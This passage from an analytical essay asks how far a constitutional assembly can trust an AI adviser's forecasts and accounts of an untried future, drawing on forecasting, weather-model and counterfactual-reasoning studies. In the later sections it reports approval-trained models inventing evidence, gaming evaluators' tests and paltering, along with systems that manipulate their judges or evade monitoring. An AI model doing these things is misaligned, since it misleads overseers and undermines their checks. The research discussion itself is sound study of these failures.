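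The choice itself can go wrong when the errors differ in size, as they do when some proposals are near the data and others are far from it. Suppose the assembly compares 100 modest reforms, judged with errors of 1, and 100 untried constitutions, judged with errors of 3. If all 200 are worthless, an untried constitution will almost always score highest, at about 7.5 against 2.5 for the best reform. Even if every reform is worth 3 and every untried constitution is worth nothing, an untried constitution will win about 19 times in 20. A search over near and distant options therefore favours the distant ones because people judge them less accurately.

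A commenter on Muehlhauser's post gives a version with boxes of gold coins. One box is accurately labeled 50. Nine others hold 45 coins each, but their labels are unreliable because someone has rolled two 20-sided dice for each box and added the difference between them to the true number. These labels read 53, 52, 37, 60, 44, 36, 56, 45 and 54. Five of these labels are higher than 50, and the obvious choice is the box marked 60, which holds fewer coins than the accurately labeled box.

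### Correcting the scores

Smith and Winkler's remedy is to combine each score with what the judge believed beforehand. If she expects proposals to be worth nothing on average, with a spread (standard deviation) of τ, and her errors have a standard deviation of σ, then a proposal that scores V has an expected worth of:

V × τ² / (τ² + σ²)

If the spread is 1, a modest reform that scored 2.5 with errors of 1 has an expected worth of 2.5 × 1/2 = 1.25. An untried constitution that scored 7.5 with errors of 3 has an expected worth of 7.5 × 1/10 = 0.75, so the assembly should prefer the reform.

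But the answer depends on τ. If untried constitutions vary three times as much in worth as modest reforms do, the expected worth of the one that scored 7.5 rises to 7.5 × 9/18 = 3.75, and the assembly should choose it after all. Another commenter complained that it wasn't obvious which prior to use. Companies that run many experiments can estimate the prior from past results. *Breaking the Winner's Curse with Bayesian Hybrid Shrinkage* (Mudd et al., 2026) reports that a correction of this kind, tested at Meta, reduced the bias more than existing methods did. The assembly has no past results on untried constitutions, so its members would have to settle on τ by argument.

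It could also have a new group judge the winning proposal from scratch. The new judges did not select it, so if their errors are independent of the old judges' errors, their average score will be close to its true worth. This helps with accidental errors but does little against a marketing world, because whatever charmed the old judges will probably charm the new ones too.

### Searching less

Armstrong's own remedy is to search less. He suggests that people settle for a world they would call "pretty cool" and choose at random among the worlds that meet that standard. Siren and marketing worlds score so well because they meet very specific conditions, so ordinary acceptable worlds should greatly outnumber them.

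He illustrates this with made-up frequencies. Suppose one world in 10¹⁰⁰ is acceptable and one in 10¹²⁰ is a siren or marketing world. People draw worlds at random and choose the one that ranks highest.

| Worlds drawn | Acceptable worlds expected | Siren or marketing worlds expected | Likely choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10⁹⁹ | 0.1 | 10⁻²¹ | An unacceptable world |
| 10¹⁰² | 100 | 10⁻¹⁸ | An acceptable world |
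| 10¹²¹ | 10²¹ | 10 | A siren or marketing world |

A search of about 10¹⁰² worlds is large enough to find a good one but unlikely to include a trap. A commenter suggested accepting the first world that passes inspection instead, and Armstrong agreed that this was better. With his numbers, the chance that the first world to pass is a trap is about one in 10²⁰, and nobody has to decide in advance how many worlds to draw. But nobody knows how rare good worlds and traps really are, and the remedy depends on traps being much rarer.

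Armstrong also suggests limiting the choice to futures that could follow from, say, 25 yes-or-no decisions. That leaves 2²⁵ futures, or about 33 million. He thinks a set this small is unlikely to include a marketing world, as long as none of the decisions would switch on an AI system that tries to impress inspectors. He also thinks the set is much more likely to include an acceptable future than 33 million random worlds, because people chose decisions they thought mattered.

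Some readers doubted that narrowing a search to higher-scoring worlds makes the result worse. One pointed out that if looking good and being good are unrelated among the worlds that pass, the highest-ranked world is on average as good as a random one, and if better-looking worlds still tend to be better, it is better than a random one. Armstrong's case requires that, near the top, better-looking worlds tend to be worse, and the reader could not find an argument for that. The reader suspected that the 25 decisions help instead because people tend to bring about futures they want, so realistic futures already reflect human values.

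Another reader offered a reason why the relation might turn negative. A world gets harder to improve as it approaches perfection, but exploiting a bias in the inspector stays about as easy. Suppose a society has 100 units of effort to divide between welfare and display. Spending x units on welfare gives it a real worth of 20√x, and its score is that worth plus 2 points for each unit spent on display. A society that spends everything on welfare has a real worth and a score of 200. The highest possible score, 250, goes to a society that spends 25 units on welfare and 75 on display, but its real worth is only 100. The reader noted that such a world may still be a good place to live. The example supports Armstrong's warning about marketing worlds, but it doesn't show that the best-looking future is likely to be a nightmare.

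The number of drafts the assembly reads may not matter. A system trained on human approval has already learned which kinds of answer people rate highly, so its first acceptable draft may have been selected by a large search before the assembly asked anything. Twenty-five choices between clauses that real countries have used would be safer than 25 choices between clauses the system wrote.

### Not knowing what it would be worth

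Even without a search, the members would have to decide how good the described society is. In the standard theory of choice, a person weighs each outcome o by its probability and adds up the results:

Σ P(o) × U(o)

Earlier sections were mostly about P, the probability, but the philosopher L. A. Paul argues that for some choices people cannot supply U, the value. Someone who has never tasted durian cannot work out from a description what eating it is like. A more serious case is having a child, which teaches parents something they could not have learned otherwise and changes what they want. Paul also imagines being offered the chance to become a vampire. Your friends who have accepted all say it is marvellous, but they are judging as vampires, so you don't know whether to trust their opinion about how you should live.

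One answer to Paul is to consult evidence about people like oneself. Researchers can ask thousands of parents how satisfied they are, and someone could use the results to decide whether to have a child without imagining parenthood. Paul thinks this would be an odd way to make such a personal choice. Relying on surveys is more natural for an assembly making a public choice, but the assembly can't survey people who have lived under the draft, because nobody has.

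People also misjudge less strange experiences. The psychologist Daniel Gilbert and his colleagues asked assistant professors how happy they would be in the years after getting or failing to get tenure, a permanent post. The professors expected a large difference. Among people who had been through the decision in the previous five years, the difference in happiness was too small to be statistically reliable. A member who imagines life without permanent laws may similarly picture the anxiety of the first expiry date and forget that people get used to things.

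Despite both points, the members can still judge some aspects of the outcome. People can know that a famine is bad without living through one, and the members can reasonably reject a constitution under which more children would die. They are much less able to judge the forms of association that have no name today, which might be the best thing about the new society or the worst. Inspection is therefore better for ruling societies out than for choosing the best of those that remain.

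### Short questions

In a later research plan, Armstrong proposes to find out what people value by asking them brief hypothetical questions. A good question calls up a single picture the person already has in mind, such as being rich instead of poor, and gets a clear answer. It does not take her through a long chain of reasoning or put her in an unusual state of mind. Armstrong worries that asking can create preferences, and that those preferences can grow more extreme as an exchange goes on. A questioner that will be rewarded for satisfying the preferences people report also has a reason to steer their answers.

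Under this method, the assembly's members would answer questions such as "Would you mind if your town had half as many people?", and somebody would compare their answers with the prediction. A question like this could reveal that they object to the smaller regions emptying out, even if the system's description made it sound harmless. The method is close to the opposite of touring a siren world, where the members would spend a week exploring the society of sixty years from now.

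Short questions work badly for unfamiliar things. Armstrong would give less weight to answers about extreme situations, such as what people would do if plants were conscious, because ideas that usually go together no longer do. Some of these ideas can still be applied. Many people prefer "natural" products, for example. It is hard to say what "natural" means in a very different world, but the word also suggests healthy, traditional and non-polluting, which are easier to apply. Similarly, "prosperous" now suggests high incomes, long lives and free time. If the draft would bring high incomes but very little free time, the members could no longer rely on the word and would have to say which of these they care about.

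Armstrong told AXRP in 2022 that there is sometimes only one real way to extend an old concept to new conditions, and sometimes there are several. He thinks there was really only one way to adapt Newton's ideas after physicists found that the measured speed of light does not depend on the observer's motion. It would be optimistic to expect only one way to extend concepts like prosperity or freedom. One reader of Armstrong's plan said that he valued positive conscious experiences but had no idea how to tell whether an arbitrary physical system was having one. Armstrong agreed that standard machine learning could not yet solve this problem.

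### Leaving the judgement to people who are better placed

If people today cannot judge a distant society, they could try to choose good judges instead. One such approach, which Christiano calls indirect normativity, defines the best outcome as whatever people would favour after long reflection, so nobody has to specify it beforehand. An early version allowed for a search through possible worlds, which gave Armstrong the idea of siren worlds.

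In the report about the guarded diamond, Christiano and colleagues describe a version in which each person judges only what is close to her:

1. A person considers the versions of herself that might exist tomorrow, depending on what the AI system does today. She asks plain questions about them, such as whether they are safe and have eaten.
2. She picks the version that she would most trust to decide next. She can also pick someone wiser.
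3. The system predicts whom that person would pick, and so on down the chain.
4. After many steps, the chain reaches someone who understands the distant future well enough to judge it. The system acts on its prediction of what that person would want.

In the example, the system is deciding whether to lock a door. If leaving it unlocked means that the person misses a meal tomorrow, she will tend to prefer the version of her future self behind the locked door. She does not need to know anything about the next century to choose between the two versions.

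Christiano and colleagues argue that the system doesn't have to predict in any detail what someone at the end of such a chain would think, a task that may seem impossible. It only has to keep people safe and their options open, then act on their wishes once they have worked them out. They assume that people are fairly easy to keep safe and content in the meantime, that the people involved are basically reasonable, and that it is acceptable for AI systems to wait.

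Small mistakes could add up. If each daily choice of delegate had a one in 10,000 chance of sending the chain permanently off course, the chance that it would still be on course after sixty years, or 21,900 days, is:

0.9999²¹⁹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.11

Christiano and colleagues accept that the process might not lead anywhere good, but they point out that ordinary life works the same way. People make choices each day that affect who they will be tomorrow, and they trust that person to choose well. The calculation also does not account for the fact that errors in ordinary life are often reversible.

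### Protecting the later judges

Deferring to future people gives an AI system an incentive to change them. If the system earns approval when people in sixty years are satisfied, it could succeed by making them easy to satisfy. Christiano and colleagues therefore want someone in one possible future to judge a different one, using the system's predictions about it. Making the inhabitants of a world easier to please would then not raise that world's score.

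That does not protect the judges from influences they cannot recognise. In another of their examples, a brilliant marketer who wants more paperclips in the world designs a ten-second advertisement. A man watches it, and five years later he decides, after what seems like sensible reflection, to spend his life making paperclips. He could examine every step of his reasoning and find nothing wrong.

Suppose an advertisement persuades a man that a life of making paperclips is worthwhile. As a defence, Christiano and colleagues suggest comparing him with the people he might have become. Before he watched the advertisement, he would have been indifferent between it and many others. If 999 out of 1,000 of these would have left him thinking such a life was a waste, the one that persuaded him is suspicious, even though nobody knows how it worked.

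Going by the majority can also give the wrong answer. Christiano and colleagues imagine a range of possible atmospheres, most of which would slowly drive people mad. They would therefore favour conditions similar to those that people are adapted to. For the assembly, that would be a reason to leave schools, families and the press much as they are while people decide on the draft. They call this their best current guess, and they are unsure whether an AI system could answer the many questions about alternative histories that the approach requires.

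### Steps that people can take back

The assembly could apply much of this without a chain of imaginary delegates. Its members would ask which next step leaves their successors safe, better informed and able to change their minds, instead of which constitution leads to the best society in sixty years. One such step is to try the draft in a single region for twelve years, long enough for one round of laws to expire.

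Suppose the old constitution is worth 0, and the draft is equally likely to be worth +10 or −10. Adopting it outright has an expected worth of 0. A trial costs 1, points to the right answer with probability a, and leads to adoption only if it goes well. The expected worth of this plan is:

½ × (10a − 10(1 − a)) − 1 = 10a − 6

This comes to 4 if the trial is perfectly reliable and 2 if it is right 80% of the time. Below 60%, the trial isn't worth running. The assembly therefore has to ask how much twelve years in one region would reveal about sixty years in the whole country. The trial would show whether panels let contract law lapse by accident and might show whether people find the system exhausting, but it probably wouldn't show what happens in a war.

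Some choices cannot be made in stages. A country cannot test driving on the other side of the road by starting with one car in ten. If one region tried doing without permanent laws, banks there might still lend freely because they could rely on permanent laws everywhere else, so the trial would provide little evidence about lending once no such laws remained. Delay can also do harm. If the old constitution is about to collapse, keeping it for twelve more years may be worse than adopting a risky replacement.

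The people who judge the trial will also have changed. Those who hated the new system may have moved away, and the youngest voters will barely remember the old one. Suppose each group rates both systems out of ten.

| Judges | Old constitution | Draft |
|---|---|---|
| Members of the assembly today | 6 | 4 |
| People raised under the old constitution | 7 | 3 |
| People raised under the draft | 3 | 8 |

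Each constitution gets its highest ratings from the people it has shaped. The people raised under the draft may like it because they know much more about it than today's members do, or because growing up under it changed their preferences, as becoming a vampire does in Paul's example. Asking people in the trial region and the rest of the country to judge each other's systems would help if both groups preferred the same one. If each preferred its own, as in the table, somebody would have to decide whose values should count, and more accurate predictions would not settle that.

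The assembly could apply the draft's rule to the draft itself, so that the old constitution would return after twelve years unless people voted to keep the new one. This safeguard would work at first. But by the fifth vote, in sixty years, few voters would have lived under the old constitution as adults, so going back would be the untried option for most of them.

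## Does accuracy near the data carry over to distant questions?

The assembly has a system whose short-range forecasts are about as accurate as those of the best human forecasters, and it wants to know how much that record supports trusting the system's forecasts over sixty years. Shulman hopes that habits of reasoning that succeed on questions people can check will also succeed on others. King and Zeng give a reason to doubt this, since models that agree near the data can disagree widely far from it. How much accuracy carries over is partly an empirical question, because in some subjects people or machines have extrapolated a long way and someone later learned the answer.

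### Forecasts from 1988 and 1997

In 1988 and 1997, the psychologist Philip Tetlock asked small groups of forecasters which countries would openly become nuclear powers within 5, 10 and 25 years. In 1997 he also asked which countries' borders would change through secession, war or negotiation. The last outcomes were known in 2022, and Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues (2024) scored the forecasts in *Long-range subjective-probability forecasts of slow-motion variables in world politics*. They compared specialists in each topic with the other forecasters and with a rule that gave every country the average rate of change that actually occurred, which nobody could have known beforehand. The table gives Brier scores, where lower is better.

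| Topic and horizon | Specialists | Other forecasters | Rule with hindsight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear weapons, 5 years | 0.02 | 0.03 | 0.02 |
| Nuclear weapons, 10 years | 0.03 | 0.06 | 0.09 |
| Nuclear weapons, 25 years | 0.05 | 0.08 | 0.10 |
| Borders, 5 years | 0.06 | 0.06 | 0.09 |
| Borders, 10 years | 0.07 | 0.07 | 0.11 |
| Borders, 25 years | 0.15 | 0.15 | 0.17 |

Accuracy fell with distance on both topics, but the forecasters still beat the rule at 25 years. On average, the nuclear specialists gave a 72% chance to the countries that became nuclear powers within 25 years and 9% to those that did not. The border specialists gave 37% to the changes that happened and 14% to the others, and did no better than the non-specialists.

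Errors grew about 2.5 times as fast on borders as on nuclear weapons, so accuracy lasted longer on the topic where specialists already had an advantage. If that held generally, the assembly could use short-range questions to find out which subjects a system understands, and trust it further ahead on those. But two topics are too few to show that it does, and the nuclear results depend on only three countries: India, Pakistan and North Korea. Forecasters also spent only about a minute on each country, and 65% of all their answers were zero. Tetlock and colleagues chose slow-changing subjects to give the forecasters a fair chance, and they acknowledge that sceptics can attribute the success to easy questions in a quiet period. In a follow-up, *Exploring the limits on Meliorism*, they write that their results undercut the common view that specialists can hardly beat well-informed generalists.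 The nuclear results support that claim, but the border results fit the common view quite well.

A single event could have reversed part of the ranking. In 1997, the nuclear specialists gave a 5% chance that someone would use a nuclear weapon in combat within ten years, and the others gave 13%. Nobody did, so the specialists scored better on their 10- and 25-year forecasts of nuclear war, with 0.01 against 0.06. If there had been a nuclear war before 2007, they would have scored worse, with 0.85 against 0.73. The peaceful outcome doesn't show whose estimate was closer to the real risk. Even with a 5% risk every year, there would have been a 28% chance of no nuclear war in 25 years (0.95²⁵). At fifty years, the two groups gave almost the same estimate, 29% and 30%, so knowing which group did better at ten years would not have helped anyone choose between them.

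Tetlock and colleagues also examined how people stretch a short forecast into a long one. If an event has a chance f of happening in each period, and the periods are independent, its chance of happening at least once in T periods is:

1 − (1 − f)ᵀ

If the old constitution has a 10% chance of collapsing in any given five years, it has a 72% chance of collapsing within sixty. Forecasters who saw a risk of at least 10% in the first five years mostly raised their later estimates by less than this calculation implies, and the nuclear specialists came closest to it. An AI system can do the calculation without error, but it assumes that the risk stays constant, which is doubtful for a constitution whose hardest moment may come when the first laws expire.

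Old published predictions would provide a larger sample, but many are hard to score. Open Philanthropy's *How accurate do long-range (≥10yr) forecasts tend to be*, a grant-maker's review of such predictions, attributes this to vague wording and to measurements that later became unreliable or unavailable. One example precise enough to check is a 1980 forecast that the world's population would be 6.35 billion in 2000, when the actual figure was about 6.1 billion. Population is relatively easy to forecast and score because it changes slowly and governments count it. The assembly could insist on precise predictions, but it could not ensure that officials would still measure income the same way sixty years from now.

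These forecasts were also distant mainly in time. They were about existing states, and none depended on a country first adopting an untried form of government.

### Storms stronger than any in training

Weather allows a more direct test because researchers can remove the relevant cases from a model's training data. In *Can AI weather models predict out-of-distribution gray swan tropical cyclones?*, Sun, Hassanzadeh and colleagues (2025) did this with FourCastNet, an AI weather model trained on past records. They trained five versions on data from 1979 to 2015. One version used all the data, and another excluded all tropical cyclones of Categories 3 to 5, the strongest three of five classes. Others excluded those storms only in the North Atlantic or only in the western Pacific. They tested the models on Category 5 storms from 2018 to 2023.

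All the versions forecast global weather about equally well, but the one trained without strong cyclones could not accurately forecast the Category 5 storms. A tester who looked only at average error could easily miss this failure. If one forecast in 1,000 concerns such a storm, and the model's error on that forecast is ten times the usual size, its average error rises by less than 1%.

Sun and colleagues found that the model did show promise in learning from strong storms in one region and forecasting them in another. This makes physical sense because strong storms form in much the same way in different oceans. *Predicting regional gray swans via translocation* examines the same kind of transfer using the 2024 rainfall in Dubai, which was unprecedented there. Evidence from citizens' panels abroad might similarly help the assembly if panels work for the same reasons in both countries. But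 the complete draft is more like the storms that were missing from the training data for every region.

Other AI weather models also do well on average but less well on unusual weather. *AI Models Still Lag Behind Traditional Numerical Models in Predicting Sudden-Turning Typhoons* (2025) found that Pangu-Weather predicted the paths of tropical cyclones from 2020 to 2024 better than physics-based models overall, but did worse on storms that turned suddenly, such as Typhoon Khanun in 2023. *Physics-based models outperform AI weather forecasts of record-breaking extremes* reports a similar weakness for record-breaking weather. Physics-based models have an advantage in these cases because their equations describe how air moves in storms of any strength.

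Newer AI models do much better on cyclones. *Operational tropical cyclone forecasting with AI* introduces WeatherNext Cyclones, a model trained on global weather and a database of past cyclones. For storms from 2023 to 2025, its forecasts were on average as accurate as those leading operational models made at least a day later. *Can AI Forecast the Extremes?* (2026) tested three recent AI models on 178 cyclones. The two operational ones improved on a leading physics-based system by a larger percentage near cyclones than globally.

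These results show that AI can forecast dangerous storms, but they do not contradict the FourCastNet experiment, because the newer models' training data still included strong storms. The WeatherNext Cyclones results also suggest that developers can correct a weakness by training on more of the relevant cases, but developers have no such cases for the draft.

### Programs with a hidden number

Language models are closer to what the assembly is using. Testing them on counterfactuals requires questions whose true answers researchers can compute. Vashishtha, Dai and colleagues (2025), in *Executable Counterfactuals*, wrote some as word problems. In one, Ravi orders catering trays for his office lunch. Each tray costs $68 before a 14% discount, plus a service fee that the problem does not state. Six trays cost $353.88 in total, and the model has to work out what 11 would have cost.

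It can work this out in three steps:

1. Infer the hidden fact from what happened. Six trays cost 6 × $68 × 0.86 = $350.88 without the fee, so the fee must be $3 for six trays, or 50 cents each.
2. Change the order from six trays to 11, and keep the fee the same.
3. Calculate the result, 11 × $68 × 0.86 + 11 × $0.50 = $648.78.

If the problem states the fee, the model can skip step 1, and the question becomes one about an intervention. GPT-4o solved 93.1% of the problems that stated the hidden amount and 68.6% of those that did not.

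Vashishtha and colleagues applied the same idea to short computer programs. Each program produces an output from a known input and a hidden number, and the model must predict what the output would have been with a different input. Sometimes several hidden numbers fit the original output, so the model must list every possible answer. The table shows how often each model got the complete list right.

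| Type of program | GPT-4o | Claude 4 Sonnet | o4-mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple branches | 25.6% | 60.6% | 76.2% |
| Longer programs with branches | 32.9% | 59.0% | 90.2% |
| Loops of unknown length | 4.4% | 46.9% | 74.4% |
| Several hidden numbers | 41.7% | 58.8% | 42.3% |

The reasoning models o4-mini and QwQ-32B were nearly perfect when they could see the programs' hidden numbers. When several numbers were hidden, they got only 42.3% and 41.3% right. The drop is specific to this type of program, since o4-mini solved most of the others. These models are more than a year old, and current ones would probably score higher. The more lasting lesson is that near-perfect results on the interventions did not predict how well a model would do on the counterfactuals. In the experiments on undoing a changed premise, Lin and colleagues likewise found that models with higher accuracy on ordinary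 questions were not always more consistent.

Some of the models' mistakes would be hard for a reader to notice. When a problem seemed too complicated, a model might assume the hidden number was 3 and calculate correctly from there. A system describing the country under the draft could likewise assume a convenient value for something nobody can observe directly, such as public trust in officials. Its conclusion could then be wrong even if the rest of its reasoning was sound.

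### Training on easy programs and testing on hard ones

Vashishtha and colleagues then tested whether training on easy counterfactuals helps with harder ones. They trained small versions of the open model Qwen2.5 on programs with simple branches and one hidden number. Some copies learned by imitating a stronger model's worked solutions. Others learned by reinforcement, which rewarded right answers and left the models to find their own methods. These are the results for the largest version they trained, which has seven billion parameters.

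| Type of program | Before training | After imitation | After reinforcement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple branches (used in training) | 13.9% | 59.0% | 67.8% |
| Longer programs with branches | 28.2% | 41.7% | 58.3% |
| Several hidden numbers | 17.9% | 23.3% | 36.3% |
| Loops of unknown length | 3.3% | 2.1% | 8.1% |

Both methods worked well on the kind of program used in training, but the benefits of imitation shrank or disappeared as the programs became less familiar. Reinforcement carried over better, doubling the score on programs with several hidden numbers and improving results on the word problems, where imitation did not help. This gives some support to Shulman's plan to train systems on questions with known answers and then use them on others.

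But the reinforced model still failed on more than nine in ten of the programs with loops. Vashishtha and colleagues had another language model grade its reasoning. Judging by the grades, it usually took the right approach but made mistakes in the calculation. Among models without this extra training, larger ones calculated more accurately than smaller ones but were no more reliable at following the three steps. A good method therefore doesn't guarantee accurate results on harder problems. For example, a political adviser could learn to ask the right questions about the draft and still get the answers wrong.

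The programs were also easier than the draft in one important way, because the model could read their rules. It had to infer a hidden number, but it knew exactly how that number affected the output. The assembly's system would have to infer both the country's hidden characteristics and how they affect its future.

### A loan at another interest rate

Tests on real decisions are less artificial, but the true answer is usually unknown. Yang (2024), in *Counterfactual Analysis via Large Language Models*, asked GPT-3.5 what would have happened to LendingClub loans at different interest rates. One borrower had repaid a loan over 36 months at 14.99%. A statistical model predicted that the borrower would have repaid it in 8 months at 13.08%, while GPT-3.5 predicted 22 months.

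GPT-3.5 and the statistical model agreed on the result and its timing in 53.8% of cases. Yang had included the statistical model's prediction in the prompt, so this figure partly reflects how often GPT-3.5 accepted a suggestion. It does not measure accuracy, because either or both models could have been wrong about any loan. Yang accepts that no direct test is possible and offers other evidence.

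Some of that evidence is about accuracy on actual loans, which Yang considers necessary but not sufficient for good counterfactuals. In the best of seven trials, GPT-3.5's predictions explained 2.84% of the variation in returns, compared with 3.48% for a standard machine-learning method. The two figures are close, but both are low, so there was little accuracy near the data that could carry over to distant questions.

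Yang also checked whether GPT-3.5's answers followed two common-sense rules. A borrower who repaid a loan should also repay it at a lower interest rate, and one who defaulted should also default at a higher rate. The answers followed the first rule in 99.6% of cases and the second in 85.3%. But the prompt included the actual outcome, so a model that repeated it every time would have satisfied both rules.

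Simply repeating the observed outcome would also have done well on Yang's remaining comparison. Under the actual interest rates, 12.34% of the loans went unpaid. Under the alternative rates, the statistical model predicted 6.22% and GPT-3.5 predicted 9.65%. Yang takes GPT-3.5's prediction as a sign that it can correct the statistical model's mistakes, because it is closer to 12.34%. But nobody knows what share of the loans would have gone unpaid under the alternative rates.

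A lender could at least test the predicted averages by randomly assigning interest rates to new borrowers, but the assembly cannot run such a test because it has only one vote.

### Losing ability and losing honesty

Trust in a system's track record depends on honest reporting as well as ability, and these studies mostly measure ability. A weather model has no reason to mislead anyone, and the program tests did not reward wrong answers. If a system gets 90% of near questions right but only 70% of distant ones, the scores alone do not show whether it is less able to answer the distant questions or is reporting less honestly.

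Tetlock and colleagues looked for one motive to misreport. They suspected that specialists might exaggerate the dangers they study to make their field seem more important. But the nuclear specialists raised fewer false alarms than the other forecasters. When they gave a country more than a 50% chance of becoming a nuclear power, they were wrong in 15 of 66 cases, compared with 37 of 83 for the others. However, Tetlock had promised the specialists anonymity, so they had little to gain from exaggerating.

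The loan study contains a more worrying example. When Yang told GPT-3.5 to answer as the borrower, it predicted that 1.7% of the loans would go unpaid. When he told it to answer as an expert on credit risk, it predicted 36.1%. The true figure was about 12%. The model and the information were the same both times, so a difference in knowledge cannot explain the gap between the two predictions. Yang suggests that when the model answered as the borrower, it may have copied people's habit of giving answers that make them look good. A system answering as the assembly's trusted adviser might copy other habits, such as reassuring its client.

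Researchers could measure this more directly by giving a system two versions of the same question, one saying that the answer will come out next month and the other saying that nobody will ever know it. If accuracy fell from 70% to 60% in the second version, the difference would be due to what the system thought people could check. Equal scores would be reassuring only if the system believed what it was told. A system as good at evading monitoring as GPT-6 Astra might recognise the experiment and behave well until it ended.

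### Tests that would show more

Developers could test AI political advisers with an experiment like the one on FourCastNet. They would train one system on all the available history and another on the same history with, for example, all federal states removed. They would then ask both systems how federal states had fared. Comparing the answers would separate the effect of the missing cases from general weaknesses in the system. Removing every trace of federal states would be hard, because histories of other countries, novels and newspapers all mention them. The test would also be limited to forms of government that people have tried, because developers would need to know the real outcomes to check the answers.

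Simulated worlds avoid that restriction. Tetlock and colleagues consider the single run of history their study's deepest shortcoming, and suggest using simulations of things like battlefields and financial markets, in which researchers can find out the true probabilities. A researcher could replay the same country under two constitutions, as in the Freeciv tests, and could also invent institutions that no real country has had. But programmers decide how the simulated citizens behave, so a system that learned those rules well might have learned only what the programmers believe about politics.

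Real long-range forecasts do not depend on anyone's model of society. AI systems could make thousands of them now, and an independent body could keep them sealed so that they do not influence events, opening some every five years. Tetlock and colleagues suggest having rival schools take turns choosing the questions, so that neither can fill the test with easy ones. They also recommend a logarithmic score for catastrophes. If a disaster happens, a forecaster who gave it a 1% chance gets a Brier score of 0.98, not much worse than the 0.81 of someone who gave it 10%. Under the logarithmic score, −ln f, where f is the probability given to what happened, the penalties are 4.6 and 2.3, so the forecaster who gave the disaster a 1% chance is penalized twice as much.

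The sixty-year outcomes would not be known until 2086, when the systems that made the forecasts would probably be long out of use. Their record would help a later assembly only if that assembly's system reasoned in a similar way. The forecasts would also omit what would have happened under the constitutions that countries rejected.

Suppose researchers nevertheless ran all these tests and found that accuracy was 90%, 80% and 70% at distances of 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3 from the data. If the draft were at 0.6, a straight line through those results would predict 40% accuracy, while a curve that levelled off soon after 0.3 might predict 65%. Both would fit the results, so a forecast of the system's accuracy would itself be model dependent. Tetlock and colleagues face the same difficulty when they extrapolate their Brier scores with a fitted curve. The assembly might not even be able to measure the draft's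 distance from the data. No country has ever let citizens' panels decide whether every law survives, so that variable's range in the data is zero, and Gower's measure would have to divide by it.

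## Can evaluators tell a sound account from a persuasive one?

If no test can establish how accurate the system is about the draft, the assembly's members will have to judge its account themselves. Supporters of debate expect people to recognise the sounder account when a rival adviser can attack the weaker one. Sceptics expect people to choose whichever account appeals to them most, as with Armstrong's siren worlds. Researchers have tested these predictions on thousands of people, though usually with topics much more familiar than an untried constitution.

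### Grading an account when nobody knows the answer

*The Illusion of What If* (Wang, Du and colleagues, 2026) introduced WhatIfBench, a set of 220 questions about what would have happened under some altered condition, such as smartphones never catching on. The researchers collected the questions from public sites, including Quora and an alternate history forum. Nobody knows the right answers, so the researchers grade the explanation instead of the conclusion.

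Each answer's final score is the average of a process score and a rubric score. For the process score, a language model splits the answer into claims, draws an arrow wherever one claim supposedly leads to another, and checks each arrow against the text. The process score is the share of arrows that pass. For the rubric score, the model grades the answer from 1 to 10 on criteria written for that question, such as whether it keeps to the premise, covers the main mechanisms and admits uncertainty.

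| Model | Process | Rubric | Final |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 65.94% | 63.31% | 64.62% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 63.39% | 54.82% | 59.11% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 60.43% | 52.24% | 56.33% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 55.78% | 54.50% | 55.12% |
| Qwen3-Max | 58.07% | 46.45% | 52.26% |
| GLM-5.1 | 54.07% | 49.92% | 51.99% |

Every model had a lower process score on history and society than on science and technology. Wang and colleagues looked for faults in the answers that scored below 60. For every model, the most common fault was a causal gap, where the answer skips a step between one event and the next. This gap appeared in 49% of GPT-5.5's weak answers and 70% of DeepSeek's. Many weak answers also had parts that did not connect, and between 15% and 39% drifted from the premise.

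The process score measures whether the text supports each causal link, not whether the link is true. Suppose the system writes that expiring laws make legislators more careful, that careful legislators write simpler laws, and that simpler laws attract investment. It states all the links clearly, so it could get full marks even if expiring laws make legislators careless. A true account that left one of its three links implicit would get 67%. The rubric brings in some outside knowledge, because one criterion is whether the answer respects what experts know about the subject. But Wang and colleagues say plainly that neither score measures real-world truth.

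The judge, OpenAI's GPT-5.4, may also have favoured the winner, OpenAI's GPT-5.5. But when the researchers repeated the grading with Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5, the ranking stayed the same and GPT-5.5's lead over Claude Opus 4.7 grew from 5.5 points to 6.2, so favouritism doesn't explain the result. The automatic scores also agreed fairly well with human graders, with a correlation of 0.83, compared with 0.94 between the humans themselves. People and models therefore largely agree on what a good explanation looks like, but this should do little to reassure the assembly if a false explanation could look good to all of them.

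### Training on approval

Developers commonly train language models to give answers that people rate highly. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tested how this training affects people's ability to judge the models' answers. One model answered questions about a long passage and argued for its answers, and evaluators had three minutes to decide whether each answer was right. Another wrote computer programs, and evaluators had ten minutes to test each one. The table shows how often evaluators misjudged the models' answers and programs before and after this training.

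| Task | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Passages, trained on ratings of similar arguments | 42.9% | 58.5% |
| Passages, trained on general user preferences | 40.8% | 48.2% |
| Programs | 31.3% | 45.7% |

Evaluators approved the trained models' answers more often, but the answers were hardly more correct. In the top row, the evaluators ended up doing worse than chance. On questions the model got wrong both before and after training, they accepted 41.0% of its answers before training and 65.1% after.

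Nobody had told the models to mislead anyone, but the question-answering model learned to invent evidence or quote selectively. The programming model learned to pass the simple tests that evaluators tended to run, and its code became harder to read. Wen and colleagues also tested a probe that had been almost perfect at detecting a model deliberately trained to write flawed code. It did no better than chance on these unintended errors.

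These were small models, and the evaluators were in a hurry. The programming reward was also based on only the two simplest tests, which reproduced the evaluators' bad habit. But *Machine Bullshit* (2025) later found a similar pattern. After approval training, more than 80% of a model's responses received the top rating, a 48% increase. On one set of tasks, the same training increased empty rhetoric, weasel words, unverified claims and paltering, which means using true statements to give a false impression.

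Someone who reads a passage more slowly can find the mistakes in an argument about it, and developers can then correct the training. But if developers reward a system for accounts of distant futures that people find convincing, no one can find the mistakes in those accounts by reading more slowly.

### How persuasive AI systems have become

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared AI systems with skilled human persuaders. British participants rated their agreement with a policy, discussed it by text with a person or an AI system, and rated it again. The strongest human group was 56 competitive debaters who had each reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition. They chose the policies, did an average of eight hours of paid research, and competed for prizes of up to £1,000.

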